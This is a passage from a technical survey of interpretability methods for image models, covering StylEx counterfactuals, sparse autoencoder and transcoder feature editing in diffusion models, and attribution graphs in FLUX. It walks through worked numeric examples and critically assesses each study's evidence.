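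StylEx therefore brings the classifier into training. An encoder converts a photograph x into a vector w, and the system appends the classifier's output for that photograph, C(x). The style channels are computed from both, and the generator produces a copy, x′. Besides the usual GAN objective, training penalizes visible differences between x and x′, and it adds a penalty if the classifier responds to them differently:

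classifier loss = sum over the classes of C(x′) × ln(C(x′)/C(x)).

If the classifier gives the original a 90% probability of disease and the copy only 50%, the loss is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the outputs agree, the loss is 0. Leaving out a tiny lesion changes few pixels but can greatly increase this loss, so training to reduce it pushes the generator toward drawing lesions.

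### Searching for the channels that matter

The AttFind search starts with images that the classifier does not assign to the target class. It raises and lowers each style channel in turn and averages the change in the classifier's logit for that class across the images. It then selects the channel with the largest average effect, removes the images on which changing that channel alone had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

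Removing images makes the search more likely to select channels that work on different images. Suppose channel A raises the logits of four images by 3, 3, 0 and 0, channel B by 2.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, and channel C by 0, 0, 2 and 2. The search selects A and removes the first two images. B has a higher average than C over all four images but no effect on the remaining two, so the search selects C next.

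To explain the label given to a single image, StylEx tries editing the selected channels for that image. In one example, the classifier had labelled a leaf "sick". StylEx encoded the photograph, found the channel edit that most increased the output for "healthy", and kept it. It then kept adding the edit that worked best with those already made until the label changed. This took three edits, none of which had much effect on the probability by itself.

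In a hypothetical example, the leaf's logit for "healthy" is −3, which gives it a probability of about 5% of being healthy. Three edits that raise the logit by 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 would each bring the probability to only 12–14% on their own. If their effects add up, all three together raise the logit to 0.3 and the probability to 57%, so the label changes to "healthy".

### How often the label changed

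The researchers tested classifiers that were at least 95% accurate on faces, animals, leaves and retinas. The table gives the share of 1,000 random images whose label they could change by editing at most ten style channels. For comparison, they also used Wu and colleagues' relevance ratio to select channels, and ran AttFind on a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Relevance ratio, ordinary training | AttFind, ordinary training | AttFind, training with the classifier |
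|---|---|---|---|
| Macular edema | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

For faces, nearly all the improvement came from the search. A channel with a high relevance ratio may not affect the classifier. For leaves and retinas, training with the classifier made a large difference, probably because the signs of disease are small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that editing ten channels was rarely enough to change the label, but editing 40 changed it in 94% of images.

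The perfect score for retinas doesn't by itself show that the edits represent disease. StylEx receives the classifier's output during training and learns to reproduce it, so it could pick up faint patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a doctor. Reassuringly, the leading edits for both retinas and leaves matched known signs of disease.

User studies tested whether people could recognise the edits. Participants saw two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With StylEx's top six attributes, participants were right 91.6% of the time for leaves, 93.3% for cats and dogs, 96% for perceived gender and 98.3% for perceived age. With the channels chosen by the relevance ratio, the figures were 91%, 65%, 78.3% and 85%, in the same order.

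Other participants described each change to a face, cat or dog in one to four words. For every StylEx attribute except one, all the descriptions shared a word, such as "glasses" for the leading attribute of the age classifier. The edits are therefore unlikely to have worked mainly through patterns people cannot see, at least in these domains.

### Koalas, teddy bears and four classifiers

Besserve and colleagues had already used edited images to compare classifiers. They ran four pretrained networks on their BigGAN hybrids of koalas and teddy bears: ResNet-V2-50, Inception-V3, NASNet-Large and Inception-ResNet-V2. For swaps at each depth of the generator, they measured how often each network recognised a koala and how often it recognised a teddy bear, and took the higher of the two rates.

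Recognition generally rose as the swaps moved towards the output layers. This is unsurprising because late swaps changed few pixels and left the picture close to an original. The networks differed most clearly for swaps in blocks 5 and 6, where Inception-ResNet-V2 did better than the others.

A high recognition rate does not show which part of the picture a classifier used, however. A network that labels every teddy bear in a tree "koala" would score well, even if it responded only to the tree. The researchers therefore also compared the labels for three randomly chosen hybrids, each roughly a teddy bear in a koala's surroundings:

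| Classifier | Hybrid 1 | Hybrid 2 | Hybrid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-V2-50 | Koala | Koala | Koala |
| Inception-V3 | Koala | Koala | Teddy bear |
| NASNet-Large | Koala | Teddy bear | Teddy bear |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | Koala | Teddy bear | Koala |

Besserve and colleagues conclude that NASNet-Large is more robust to a change of surroundings, and that some classifiers may rely on the background and others on the object. Three images are too few to rank the networks. Some hybrids also combine a teddy bear's texture with a koala's colour, so a network that labels one "koala" might be responding to the colour of the fur rather than to the tree.

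The entropy of a classifier's output is high when the classifier divides its probability among many classes. For edits to block 6, ResNet-V2-50's entropy was higher with the group of channels that gave poorer pictures. For edits to block 5, it was high for hybrids that combined the shapes of a cock and an ostrich. High entropy may therefore mean either that the picture is poor or that the animal is ambiguous.

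### When the edit changes something else

The main difficulty with these tests is that a changed label may result from a flaw in the generator. Suppose a classifier's score is twice the strength of a smile and doesn't depend on lipstick. If an edit meant to add lipstick also strengthens the smile by 0.3, the score rises by 0.6, and the classifier appears to respond to lipstick.

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes this problem for a smile classifier. The edited face must look realistic, and the edit must not change whether people see a smile. Visual inspection of random faces supported the second condition, but the paper leaves a larger test with human judges to future work.

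An edit can also change the classifier's label without changing any meaningful property of the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) distinguishes useful counterfactual images from adversarial examples, whose changes are often barely visible and can resemble random noise. Ideally, each counterfactual changes only one concept.

Editing one property may legitimately change others, because one property can cause another. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) therefore starts from a known causal graph that specifies how attributes affect each other. With this method, an attractiveness classifier showed bias with respect to pale skin but not necklaces, though this conclusion depends on the graph being correct.

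To filter out bad edits, StylEx's search discards a channel if the logit for a class rises on average both when the channel increases and when it decreases. Changing a real property in opposite directions should usually move the logit in opposite directions, while damage to the picture may move it the same way in both cases. This check does not detect an edit that consistently changes two properties together.

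### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

In a follow-up study of medical images, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) applied StylEx to eight prediction tasks on retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. They excluded the first 2,048 of 5,952 style channels because editing these tended to cause coarse and often unrealistic changes. They also trained most of the classifiers to predict age or sex, to see whether an edit affected those predictions as well.

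One edit made eyeliner thicker and raised the predicted probabilities of low haemoglobin and of the patient being female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so a panel of medical and social scientists concluded that the classifier was probably using makeup as a sign of sex. They recommended correcting this before anyone considered using such a model.

The extra prediction shows that sex is involved, but not how. The classifier may associate eyeliner with women, or the edit may have made the eye look more feminine in some other way. Adding only eyeliner to the original photographs with ordinary image-editing software would help distinguish these explanations.

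Another edit thickened the corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea that is more common in older people. This lowered the predicted probability of poor blood-sugar control, even though the blood marker for poor control normally rises with age. The panel thought this was because the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained tended to be healthier.

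Lang and colleagues present such findings as hypotheses and make no causal claims about disease. An expert chose the attributes to discuss partly because they were clear and looked realistic, and the experts saw other changes that they could not explain. The examples therefore probably make the edits seem easier to interpret than they usually are.

*CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) used StylEx to explain classifiers for three conditions visible in chest X-rays. AttFind, which tests 3,040 style channels one by one, changed the label in 94% to 96% of images but took 12 hours. The paper's faster search, EigenFind, tests eight directions that each combine many channels. It changed the label in 91% to 95% of images and took five minutes.

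The faster search makes it harder to isolate one property. In one example, an edit added a pacemaker to the image and made the classifier detect an enlarged heart. Atad and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned to associate pacemakers with heart disease. That is plausible, but if the edit also widened the heart, we could not tell from the changed label which of the two changes the classifier responded to.

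### Checking the edit as well as the label

More recent tests often use diffusion models. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that builds a classifier into the generator and lets users switch named concepts on and off. On face photographs, it changed the label at least as often as methods with a separate classifier, and its images stayed closer to the originals. But the method preserves correlations between concepts, so switching one may change others.

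Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of side effect in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Their classifier predicts a genetic marker, microsatellite instability, from stained tissue of colorectal tumours. Edits that changed its prediction often altered the colour of the stain as well as the structure of the tissue. The researchers therefore made two further versions of each image, one with only the new stain and one with only the new structure, and computed

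stain's share = ½ × [(stain only − original) + (both − structure only)],

where each term is the classifier's logit for that version. If the logits are 0 for the original, 1 with only the new stain, 6 with only the new structure and 9 with both, the stain's share is ½ × (1 + 3), or 2. The structure accounts for the other 7.

Edits towards instability raised the logit by a median of 8.9. Structure accounted for a median of 7.4 and stain for a median of 1.1, so staining explains only a small part of the effect. These shares are approximate because the stain-transfer method cannot separate stain perfectly from tissue.

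The outputs of three independent classifiers also shifted in the intended direction, so the edits probably did not merely exploit a quirk of one network. However, all four classifiers had learned from the same training data, so they could share a shortcut. When experts judged individual images in this and the study's other tasks, they recognised most of the synthetic ones but mistook 41.7% of them for real.

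In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) check whether each edit changed the intended property. They edit sparse autoencoder features, which are learned directions in a network's activations, and use a diffusion model to produce the new image. They then pass this image through the encoder again and count a changed label only if the intended feature also moved in the requested direction.

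To test the method, researchers selected training photographs so that a classifier would learn to use water jets to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats. A quick linear approximation of the classifier predicted that editing the water-jet feature would change 444 labels. In the generated images, 109 labels changed, and 92 of these changes passed the check. For another feature, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", the approximation predicted 309 changes, but only four passed. Ranking features by the approximation alone would have put this one second.

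The method also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier for freight and passenger cars responded to a view along railway tracks, and 40 edits that changed its label passed the check. Some of these edits removed the car, and the classifier labelled the empty track "freight car". Bender and colleagues acknowledge that the track edits often rearranged the whole scene. Their check confirms that the intended feature changed, but not that everything else stayed the same.

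They also retrained the classifiers on edited images, keeping the original labels whenever an edit had changed only a shortcut. Accuracy on real photographs improved, which would be unlikely if the edits had added only meaningless patterns. For boats, average accuracy rose from 95.5% to 98.1%, mostly because of gains on images without a water jet, as expected if the classifier had relied on jets. For railway cars, it rose from 96.4% to 97.2%. But in images with tracks, the original classifier had misclassified only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars, so this smaller gain may come from correcting one or two photographs.

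## Learned features in place of raw channels in diffusion models

Each feature that Bender and colleagues edited is a direction, which is a list of weights with one for every channel in a layer. An edit along a direction changes all those channels in fixed proportions. Researchers often edit diffusion models this way because a single channel is a less natural unit there than in a face GAN.

### One channel, several concepts

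A style channel in StyleGAN2 acts once per image, in a network that generates one kind of image. In a diffusion model, a single channel may help place objects in an early denoising step and refine their texture in a late one. Channels that produce a horse for one prompt must also help produce a kitchen for another, and the model has to generate many more such concepts than it has channels.

One channel may contribute to several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron that responds strongly to both circles and squares in a model that relates images to text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has channels, so the concepts have to share channels. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that sharing can also occur when there are enough channels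 for every concept. If the concepts lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the channels, each channel still contributes to several of them. In both cases, overwriting one channel affects more than one concept.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh edited diffusion images in 2022 by changing activations at the bottleneck of the U-Net, where the feature maps are smallest. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) cite that work as evidence that diffusion models have a semantically meaningful latent space. They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden layers of the text-to-image model SDXL Turbo to find directions in its latent space without labels.

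### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of a finished generator. At each position in the image, it takes the list x of all the layer's channel values and computes

z = σ(W_enc × (x − b) + c),

x̂ = W_dec × z + b.

The list z has one number per feature, which measures how active that feature is. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b and c are constants. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible.

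Suppose a layer has two channels, and the SAE has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8) for fur and (0.8, −0.6) for stripes. To keep the sums short, let the constants be zero and let the encoder use the same weights. For the activation (2, 1), the features are

fur = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2,

stripes = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

To remove the stripes, we subtract their direction once, which gives (1.2, 1.6). The fur feature is still 2 and the stripes feature is 0. If we set the first channel to zero instead, the activation becomes (0, 1). This also removes the stripes, but the fur feature drops from 2 to 0.8.

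Each feature is a mixture of channels, so a feature edit, unlike hybridization, has no strict boundary between edited and unedited channels. The appearances in PandA were already such mixtures, but an SAE learns thousands of them and lets only a few be active at any position.

SAEs usually have more features than the layer has channels, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. If a third feature, for metal, had the direction (1, 0), adding one unit of it would raise the fur feature by 0.6. Editing even one feature can therefore have side effects.

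The SAEs for SDXL Turbo have 5,120 features for layers with 1,280 channels. Surkov and colleagues insert a feature by adding its direction, multiplied by a chosen strength, at the positions where they want it. They trained the SAEs on images generated in a single step, but the features also worked in the ordinary SDXL model, which takes many steps. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses SAEs to remove a concept by multiplying its features by a negative number.

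### Choosing a feature from a text query

A user who wants a red dress in the image still has to find the right feature among thousands. To find such features, Surkov and colleagues compared the features of the original image with those of a second image that already had the desired property. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a text query.

They generate 10,000 images and, for each feature, find the 64 images in which it is most active. From each image they cut out a small patch around the position with the highest activation. SigLIP 2, a network that maps images and text to vectors in the same space, converts each patch to a vector e. The feature's visual centroid is the weighted sum

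v = a₁ × e₁ + a₂ × e₂ + … + a₆₄ × e₆₄,

scaled to length 1, where each a is the feature's activation at that patch. SigLIP 2 also converts the query to a vector, and the method selects the feature whose centroid is closest to it in direction.

The query "red dress" can select a feature for dresses instead of one for red. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried contrastive retrieval, which first subtracts the vector for "dress" from the query vector. In an invented two-dimensional example, "dress" is (1, 0) and "red dress" is (0.8, 0.6). A dress feature with the centroid (1, 0) scores 0.8 on the full query, and a red feature with the centroid (0, 1) scores 0.6. After the subtraction, the query is (−0.2, 0.6), which points away from the dress feature and towards the red one.

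To edit an image, Xu and colleagues run a segmentation network on the unedited picture to outline the dress. They then generate the picture again from the same noise and prompt, adding the feature's direction inside the outline at every denoising step.

### How well one feature steers

Xu and colleagues tested three diffusion transformers. SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt can each generate an image in one step. The third, SANA, is SANA-Sprint's slower teacher model, and the researchers reused SANA-Sprint's SAEs for it. In a transformer, a channel is one entry in the list of numbers that the network holds for each image patch. The edited layer has 1,152 channels, and each SAE has 18,432 features.

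The benchmark has 1,000 edits, such as turning a green dress red or straight hair curly. The gain is the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the edited object and the query. The outside change is the visible difference outside the object, measured with LPIPS.

For comparison, the researchers also rewrote the prompt. A third approach, the dense difference, uses no SAE but requires an image generated from the rewritten prompt. Its direction is the new object's average activation minus the original object's. The table shows results for one of the 15 SAEs tested on each model, with all values multiplied by 1,000.

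| Edit | SANA-Sprint: gain | Outside change | Nitro: gain | Outside change | SANA: gain | Outside change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 393 | 36.4 | 290 | 39.3 | 421 |
| Dense difference | 38.8 | 147 | 29.0 | 60 | 34.8 | 219 |
| One feature, full query | 26.2 | 164 | 21.5 | 56 | 23.1 | 224 |
| One feature, contrastive | 33.4 | 166 | 21.7 | 52 | 30.0 | 242 |

With the best SAE for each model, a single feature achieved 86% of the dense difference's gain on SANA-Sprint and SANA, and 78% on Nitro. Contrastive retrieval had a higher average gain than the full query for all 15 SAEs on all three models. Colours and textures were easier to change than state or shape, such as opening an umbrella.

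These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each image, the researchers tried ten strengths and reported the one with the highest gain. A random direction might also show a small gain if given the best of ten attempts, but the benchmark doesn't test one for comparison. SigLIP 2 selected the features, chose the strengths and scored the results, so its mistakes could count as successes. The advantage of contrastive retrieval is more reliable, since both kinds of query had the same choice of strengths.

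A single feature was not consistently more local than the dense difference. With contrastive retrieval, all 15 SAEs changed the surroundings more than the dense difference did on both SANA models, and less on Nitro. The outline limits where the edit enters the network, but attention can carry its effects to other patches. In one red-dress example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change outside the outline without increasing the gain.

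### Suppressing a style

Xu and colleagues included a stronger control when they used single features to remove artistic styles. For each of ten styles, they chose the feature whose share of the total activation most exceeded its share for the other styles. Wherever the feature's activation exceeded a threshold, they multiplied that activation by the negative of the feature's average for that style. If the average is 2, an activation of 3 becomes −6.

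A style classifier failed to recognise the style in 53.8% of SANA-Sprint images and 44.0% of Nitro images after the matching feature in the selected SAEs was edited. Editing a feature for a different style gave 3.5% and 1.2%. These match the classifier's error rates on unedited images, so the mismatched edits had essentially no effect on recognition. After the matching edits, classifiers still recognised the other styles and the objects in at least 92% of images.

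The averages combine very different results for individual styles. On SANA-Sprint, the edit removed Mosaic from all images and Neon Lines from only 2.5%. On Nitro, it removed Neon Lines from 90% and Mosaic from 32.5%. Some images counted as successes still had visible brushwork or mosaic structure.

Stronger suppression usually damaged other styles or objects. One SAE for SANA-Sprint suppressed 89.0% of the target styles, but only 52.6% of images in the other styles remained recognisable, and the mismatched edit suppressed 49.5%. The researchers avoided such cases by requiring average recognition of other styles and objects to stay at or above 90%. However, they chose the SAEs on the same images they used for the final scores, so scores on new images could be lower.

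### What the autoencoder leaves out

An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately. In the layer that Xu and colleagues edited, their SAEs left about 3% to 7% of the variance unexplained. In the deepest layer they studied, the SAEs for SANA-Sprint left 7% to 25% unexplained.

The usual editing methods calculate the change in the selected feature's contribution and add only that change to the original activation, instead of replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction. This avoids damaging the image because it keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. However, an edit cannot remove any part of a concept that the SAE missed.

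A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a useful set of features either. In an early layer of Nitro, one SAE explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. A few very large activations might account for most of the variance there, so representing anything else would barely improve the reconstruction. Across the SAEs used for steering, only 41.3% of the features were active in the 64 images required for retrieval.

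A learned feature also may not be a unit that the network itself uses. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features when only the random seed changed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2021 finding that the top-activating examples for random directions look coherent about as often as those for trained neurons. A consistent set of patches is therefore weak evidence by itself that the network uses a feature, and the effect of editing the feature is a better test.

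### Features that enter at one denoising step

D-Scope adds the same direction at every step, but a property may appear in the image at a particular step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) trains one SAE on activations from several steps. These activations come from a U-Net layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded at six points during a 50-step generation.

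Much of the activation at each point simply continues from the previous one. A linear prediction from the previous point explained about two thirds of the variance. An ordinary SAE trained on the whole sequence would spend many features on this repeated content, so the researchers subtract the prediction:

residualₜ = xₜ − (Wₜ × xₜ₋₁ + bₜ).

They then train the SAE on the first activation and the five residuals. Suppose a property appears at the third point and halves at each later one, giving 0, 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. If the prediction is half the previous value, the residuals are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the only nonzero value is at the point where the property appeared.

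In the resulting SAE, 64% of the features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4% for an SAE trained on the raw sequence. This measure favours the new method because both use the same linear prediction. With simple differences between points, the gap was smaller, at 59% compared with 37%.

In a better test, the researchers took 290 pairs of prompts and switched from one prompt to the other, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They then estimated when the switch happened from the five features whose activity changed most. The estimate was right in 60% of cases, compared with 25%, the chance level, for the SAE trained on raw sequences.

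The timing of the features is clearer than their meaning. The images that most activated one early feature all had a woman as the main subject, and those for a middle feature showed the front of a house. Of eight selected late features, only one had top images that shared an object, a necklace on a display bust. In a separate test, five features also did not indicate what kind of edit the prompt had made.

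This SAE reconstructed 47% of the variance of the original activations, compared with 58% for the ordinary version. It trades some accuracy about what is present at each point for information about what has just changed.

### Are simpler edits as good?

Yeung and colleagues also compared steering methods at the same amount of image distortion. At the larger of two distortion levels, their SAE raised similarity to the target prompt by 0.337. Adding the average activation difference without an SAE raised it by 0.319, and the 95% intervals overlapped almost completely. Passing the difference through an SAE therefore brought no clear benefit. The comparison did not test steering with one feature, because the SAE edits used the full difference between two images' feature activations.

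Surkov and colleagues reached a more favourable result on SDXL Turbo. They transferred features from one generated image to another, for example from a pig to a bunny. In eight of nine categories, SAE features gave a better balance between making the edit and preserving the original than individual neurons or the plain activation difference. The exception was deleting objects, where a common failure was the object moving elsewhere. They still described the plain difference as highly effective, and the SAE edits became more similar to the plain-difference edits as they transferred more features.

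The evidence from language models is also mixed. Xu and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and simple baselines beat SAE steering, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The choice of features may matter a great deal. In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) compares five selection methods on SDXL Turbo, using 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles. SAeUron ranks features by how much more of the activation they take up on images of the object than on other images, and generates many test images to choose their number and strength. ESSI uses the same ranking but considers only the object's outline. It keeps the smallest set of features that lets a linear classifier locate the object almost as well as all the features do. Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing (OSP) also select features for a classifier, while CASL trains an additional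 mapping from features to concepts.

| Selection method | Objects removed | Other objects still recognised | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.48 |
| ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 69.4% | 99.6% | 2.52 |
| OSP | 61.5% | 99.3% | 1.88 |
| CASL | 19.1% | 81.2% | 0.51 |

Removal can thus be precise, at least as measured by an object classifier, but insertion was much less precise. The insertion ratio divides the change in the classifier's score for the added object by the average change for the other 19 objects. Even the best method's ratio was only 2.64. Some change in the other scores is unavoidable, because inserting a sandwich where there was a bear should also lower the score for bears. CASL may have done badly because it was designed and tested on a different model, mainly with faces.

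ESSI selects features with about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron, but the results in the table also required a search for the best strength, which reduces the advantage to about eightfold. Baker also tried an automatic way to choose the strength that needs little computation. It aims for a strength at which a classifier misses the object in at least 95% of the relevant patches of the edited layer. With this method, ESSI left the object recognisable in 32% of the final images. Later layers and the prompt can restore what an edit removes from one layer.

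Baker acknowledges that channels may be less polysemantic than researchers assume, so SAEs might be unnecessary. The comparison can't show whether this is true, because all five methods use an SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that SAEs can find interpretable features even without superposition, so their success doesn't prove that superposition was present.

### Editing the prompt's encoding instead

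Some methods use an SAE but never edit the image generator. In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) train one on the output of T5, a text encoder that turns each word of a prompt into a vector. They compare pairs of prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" to find the features that differ, then combine the results from 100 pairs into one direction d. The new vector for the word "woman" is

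new e = decode(encode(e) + ω × d),

where ω sets the strength. A user can make one person in a picture laugh a little or a lot without changing another. The strength increases during denoising, so that the layout can form before the edit takes full effect.

The same directions worked in Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, two generators that use T5. In a user study with 390 comparisons, participants preferred the results to those of four other methods in 70% to 93% of cases. This is good evidence that the editing tool is useful, but it reveals little about the hidden channels that produce a laugh in the image, because the method changes only the instruction given to the generator, which then processes it as usual.

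Some edits failed because they also changed other properties. Adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green made it look like a cartoon. Kamenetsky and colleagues suggest that the image model ties these properties together, so an SAE on the text cannot fully separate them.

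## Groups of components across the layers of diffusion models

An edit to one layer can have a weak effect because later layers restore what it removed. Swapping channels in two successive layers helped in BEGAN, but a diffusion transformer has dozens of blocks and runs all of them at every denoising step. Two methods therefore search many layers at once. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces which earlier features activate a later one. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) ranks whole components by their effect on an attribute that the user names.

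### Tracing a feature back through the network

Mazur and colleagues studied FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image in four steps. In its first 19 blocks, the image patches and the words of the prompt form two parallel streams. The streams exchange information through attention, and each then passes through its own feed-forward layer. Every layer adds its output to a running total at each position, and the next layer takes that total as its input.

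A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point, but not how a feature passes through the next feed-forward layer. Mazur and colleagues therefore trained 32 transcoders, which have a similar structure but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. There is one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, and each has 49,152 features.

To link features in different layers, they choose a prompt, a denoising step and a target feature. They then hold the attention weights and the scale of each normalization at the values they have for this image. With these fixed, the target's value before its ReLU is a plain sum:

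target value = contribution₁ + contribution₂ + … + constant,

contribution = activation of the source feature × weight.

The weight is the change in the target when the source adds one more unit of its direction to the running total. The sum includes features from both streams, the network's inputs and the transcoders' errors. The researchers repeat the calculation for the most influential sources, then for the sources of those, up to 1,000 times. This produces an attribution graph, a diagram in which arrows with positive or negative weights connect earlier features to later ones. One graph takes about 40 minutes to compute on a single processor.

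The graph initially has a separate node for each position where a feature matters, and a typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes. Summing each feature's nodes across positions reduces this to about 900, and dropping the least influential nodes leaves about 310. The researchers then merge features that are active on the same words into groups of two to six, called supernodes. To test a group, they multiply its activations by a chosen strength at every position, usually at every denoising step, and look at the finished image.

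### A white stop sign

FLUX.1[schnell] often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. To find out why, Mazur and colleagues started from a feature in block 10 of the image stream that is active on red areas of any object. In that feature's attribution graph, text features for red things were active on the words "stop sign" and had positive weights. Features for the requested colour had negative weights, but the positive weights were stronger.

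With invented numbers, suppose the stop-sign feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 2, and the white feature has 3 and −1.5. If everything else adds −0.5, the red feature's value is

4 × 2 + 3 × (−1.5) − 0.5 = 3,

so it is active. Without the stop-sign feature, the value would be −5 and the ReLU would set it to zero.

This suggested that suppressing the red feature alone would not be enough, because the words "stop sign" would still steer the image towards red. The researchers tested this on the stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate, with 30 random seeds each. Suppressing only the red feature produced the requested colour for a minority of seeds. When they also suppressed three of the associated text features, 26 to 30 of the 30 images for each prompt had the right colour.

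Editing four features could work better than editing one simply because it changes more. The researchers therefore compared several ways of choosing the three companion features, using the same three prompts and five new ones. The percentages in the table are out of 240 images.

| Choice of the three companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit at all | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
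| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph's advantage over the second-best choice in producing the right colour is not statistically significant. The graph's choice also destroyed fewer objects, but this difference shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points when a vision-language model labelled the images instead of the human annotator. Of the 33 objects that the graph's choice destroyed, 30 were blue strawberries from a single prompt. On a second model, FLUX.1[dev], the graph's choice had a clearer lead. Among images that were red before the edit, it gave the requested colour in 81.9%, against 62.7% for features that are active together.

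This test used a strength of −80, which turns an activation of 2 into −160, although a transcoder never produces a negative activation by itself. The edit does much more than remove a feature, and at this strength even editing a feature with a small normal role might change the picture. A control from another case study makes this less likely as a general explanation, because editing two features that the graph ranked as unimportant for reflections, at a strength of −30, left all 85 images unchanged.

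### Ten blind tests

The colour comparison was one of ten tests in which annotators labelled pairs of images without knowing which edit had produced them. Three annotators labelled each pair in five of the tests, and one annotator labelled each pair in the other five. Agreement among the three, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

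| Outcome counted | Edit suggested by the graph | Comparison | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat disappears | Cat features suppressed in steps 1–2: 72.2% | Same edit in steps 3–4: 0% | 3 |
| Baseball bat becomes a plain stick | Features for related words suppressed: 87.5% | Features for the bat itself: 27.1% | 3 |
| Dog becomes a cat | Dog features and a cat-suppressing feature: 36.1% | Dog features alone: 2.8% | 3 |
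| "Bat" means a baseball bat | Baseball features at strength 100: 70% | At strength 30: 33% | 3 |
| Red object moves to the right | "Left" suppressed and "right" amplified: 85% | "Left" suppressed: 39% | 3 |
| Object has the requested colour | Companions from the graph: 82.1% | Companions active together: 76.7% | 1 |
| Water or mirror intact after its reflection fades | Earlier reflection feature: 86.4% | Later reflection feature: 37.5% | 1 |
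| Blue object turns red | Stray red features amplified: 25% | Surroundings turn red instead: 62.5% | 1 |
| Average number of objects, with five requested | "Seven" amplified: 8.05 | No edit: 5.31 | 1 |
| No cat in "a room without a cat" | "Empty" features amplified: 12.5% | No edit: 8.75% | 1 |

Several of these edits needed features from more than one group. For example, inverting the cat-suppressing feature alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone did so in only one of 36 images. But the edit strengths also differed, at −60 for the dog features alone and −20 for both groups together. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore does not isolate the second group's contribution.

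The result for the baseball bat depends heavily on whether the annotators or the vision-language model judged the images. The annotators found that the bat had lost its identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of images, compared with only 37.5% for the model, which labelled many of the stick-like objects as clear baseball bats. In the other nine tests, the model's labels confirmed the direction of every comparison, usually with similar numbers.

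The usable range of strengths can be narrow. When the researchers suppressed "left" and amplified "right" at a strength of 3, almost nothing moved. The edit worked at 10, but at 30 it degraded 59 of 80 images beyond recognition.

These tests do not measure how often an attribution graph leads to a successful edit. The researchers inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and looked at 50 to 100 nodes in each. They say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the edit later worked. They also report weak results, which supports this. For instance, amplifying "empty" barely helped to remove the cat, and amplifying "five" raised the average count to 6.44, further from the requested five. But they could not derive a test from a graph that nobody could interpret, so the published graphs are probably easier to understand than most.

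### Scoring components by an attribute

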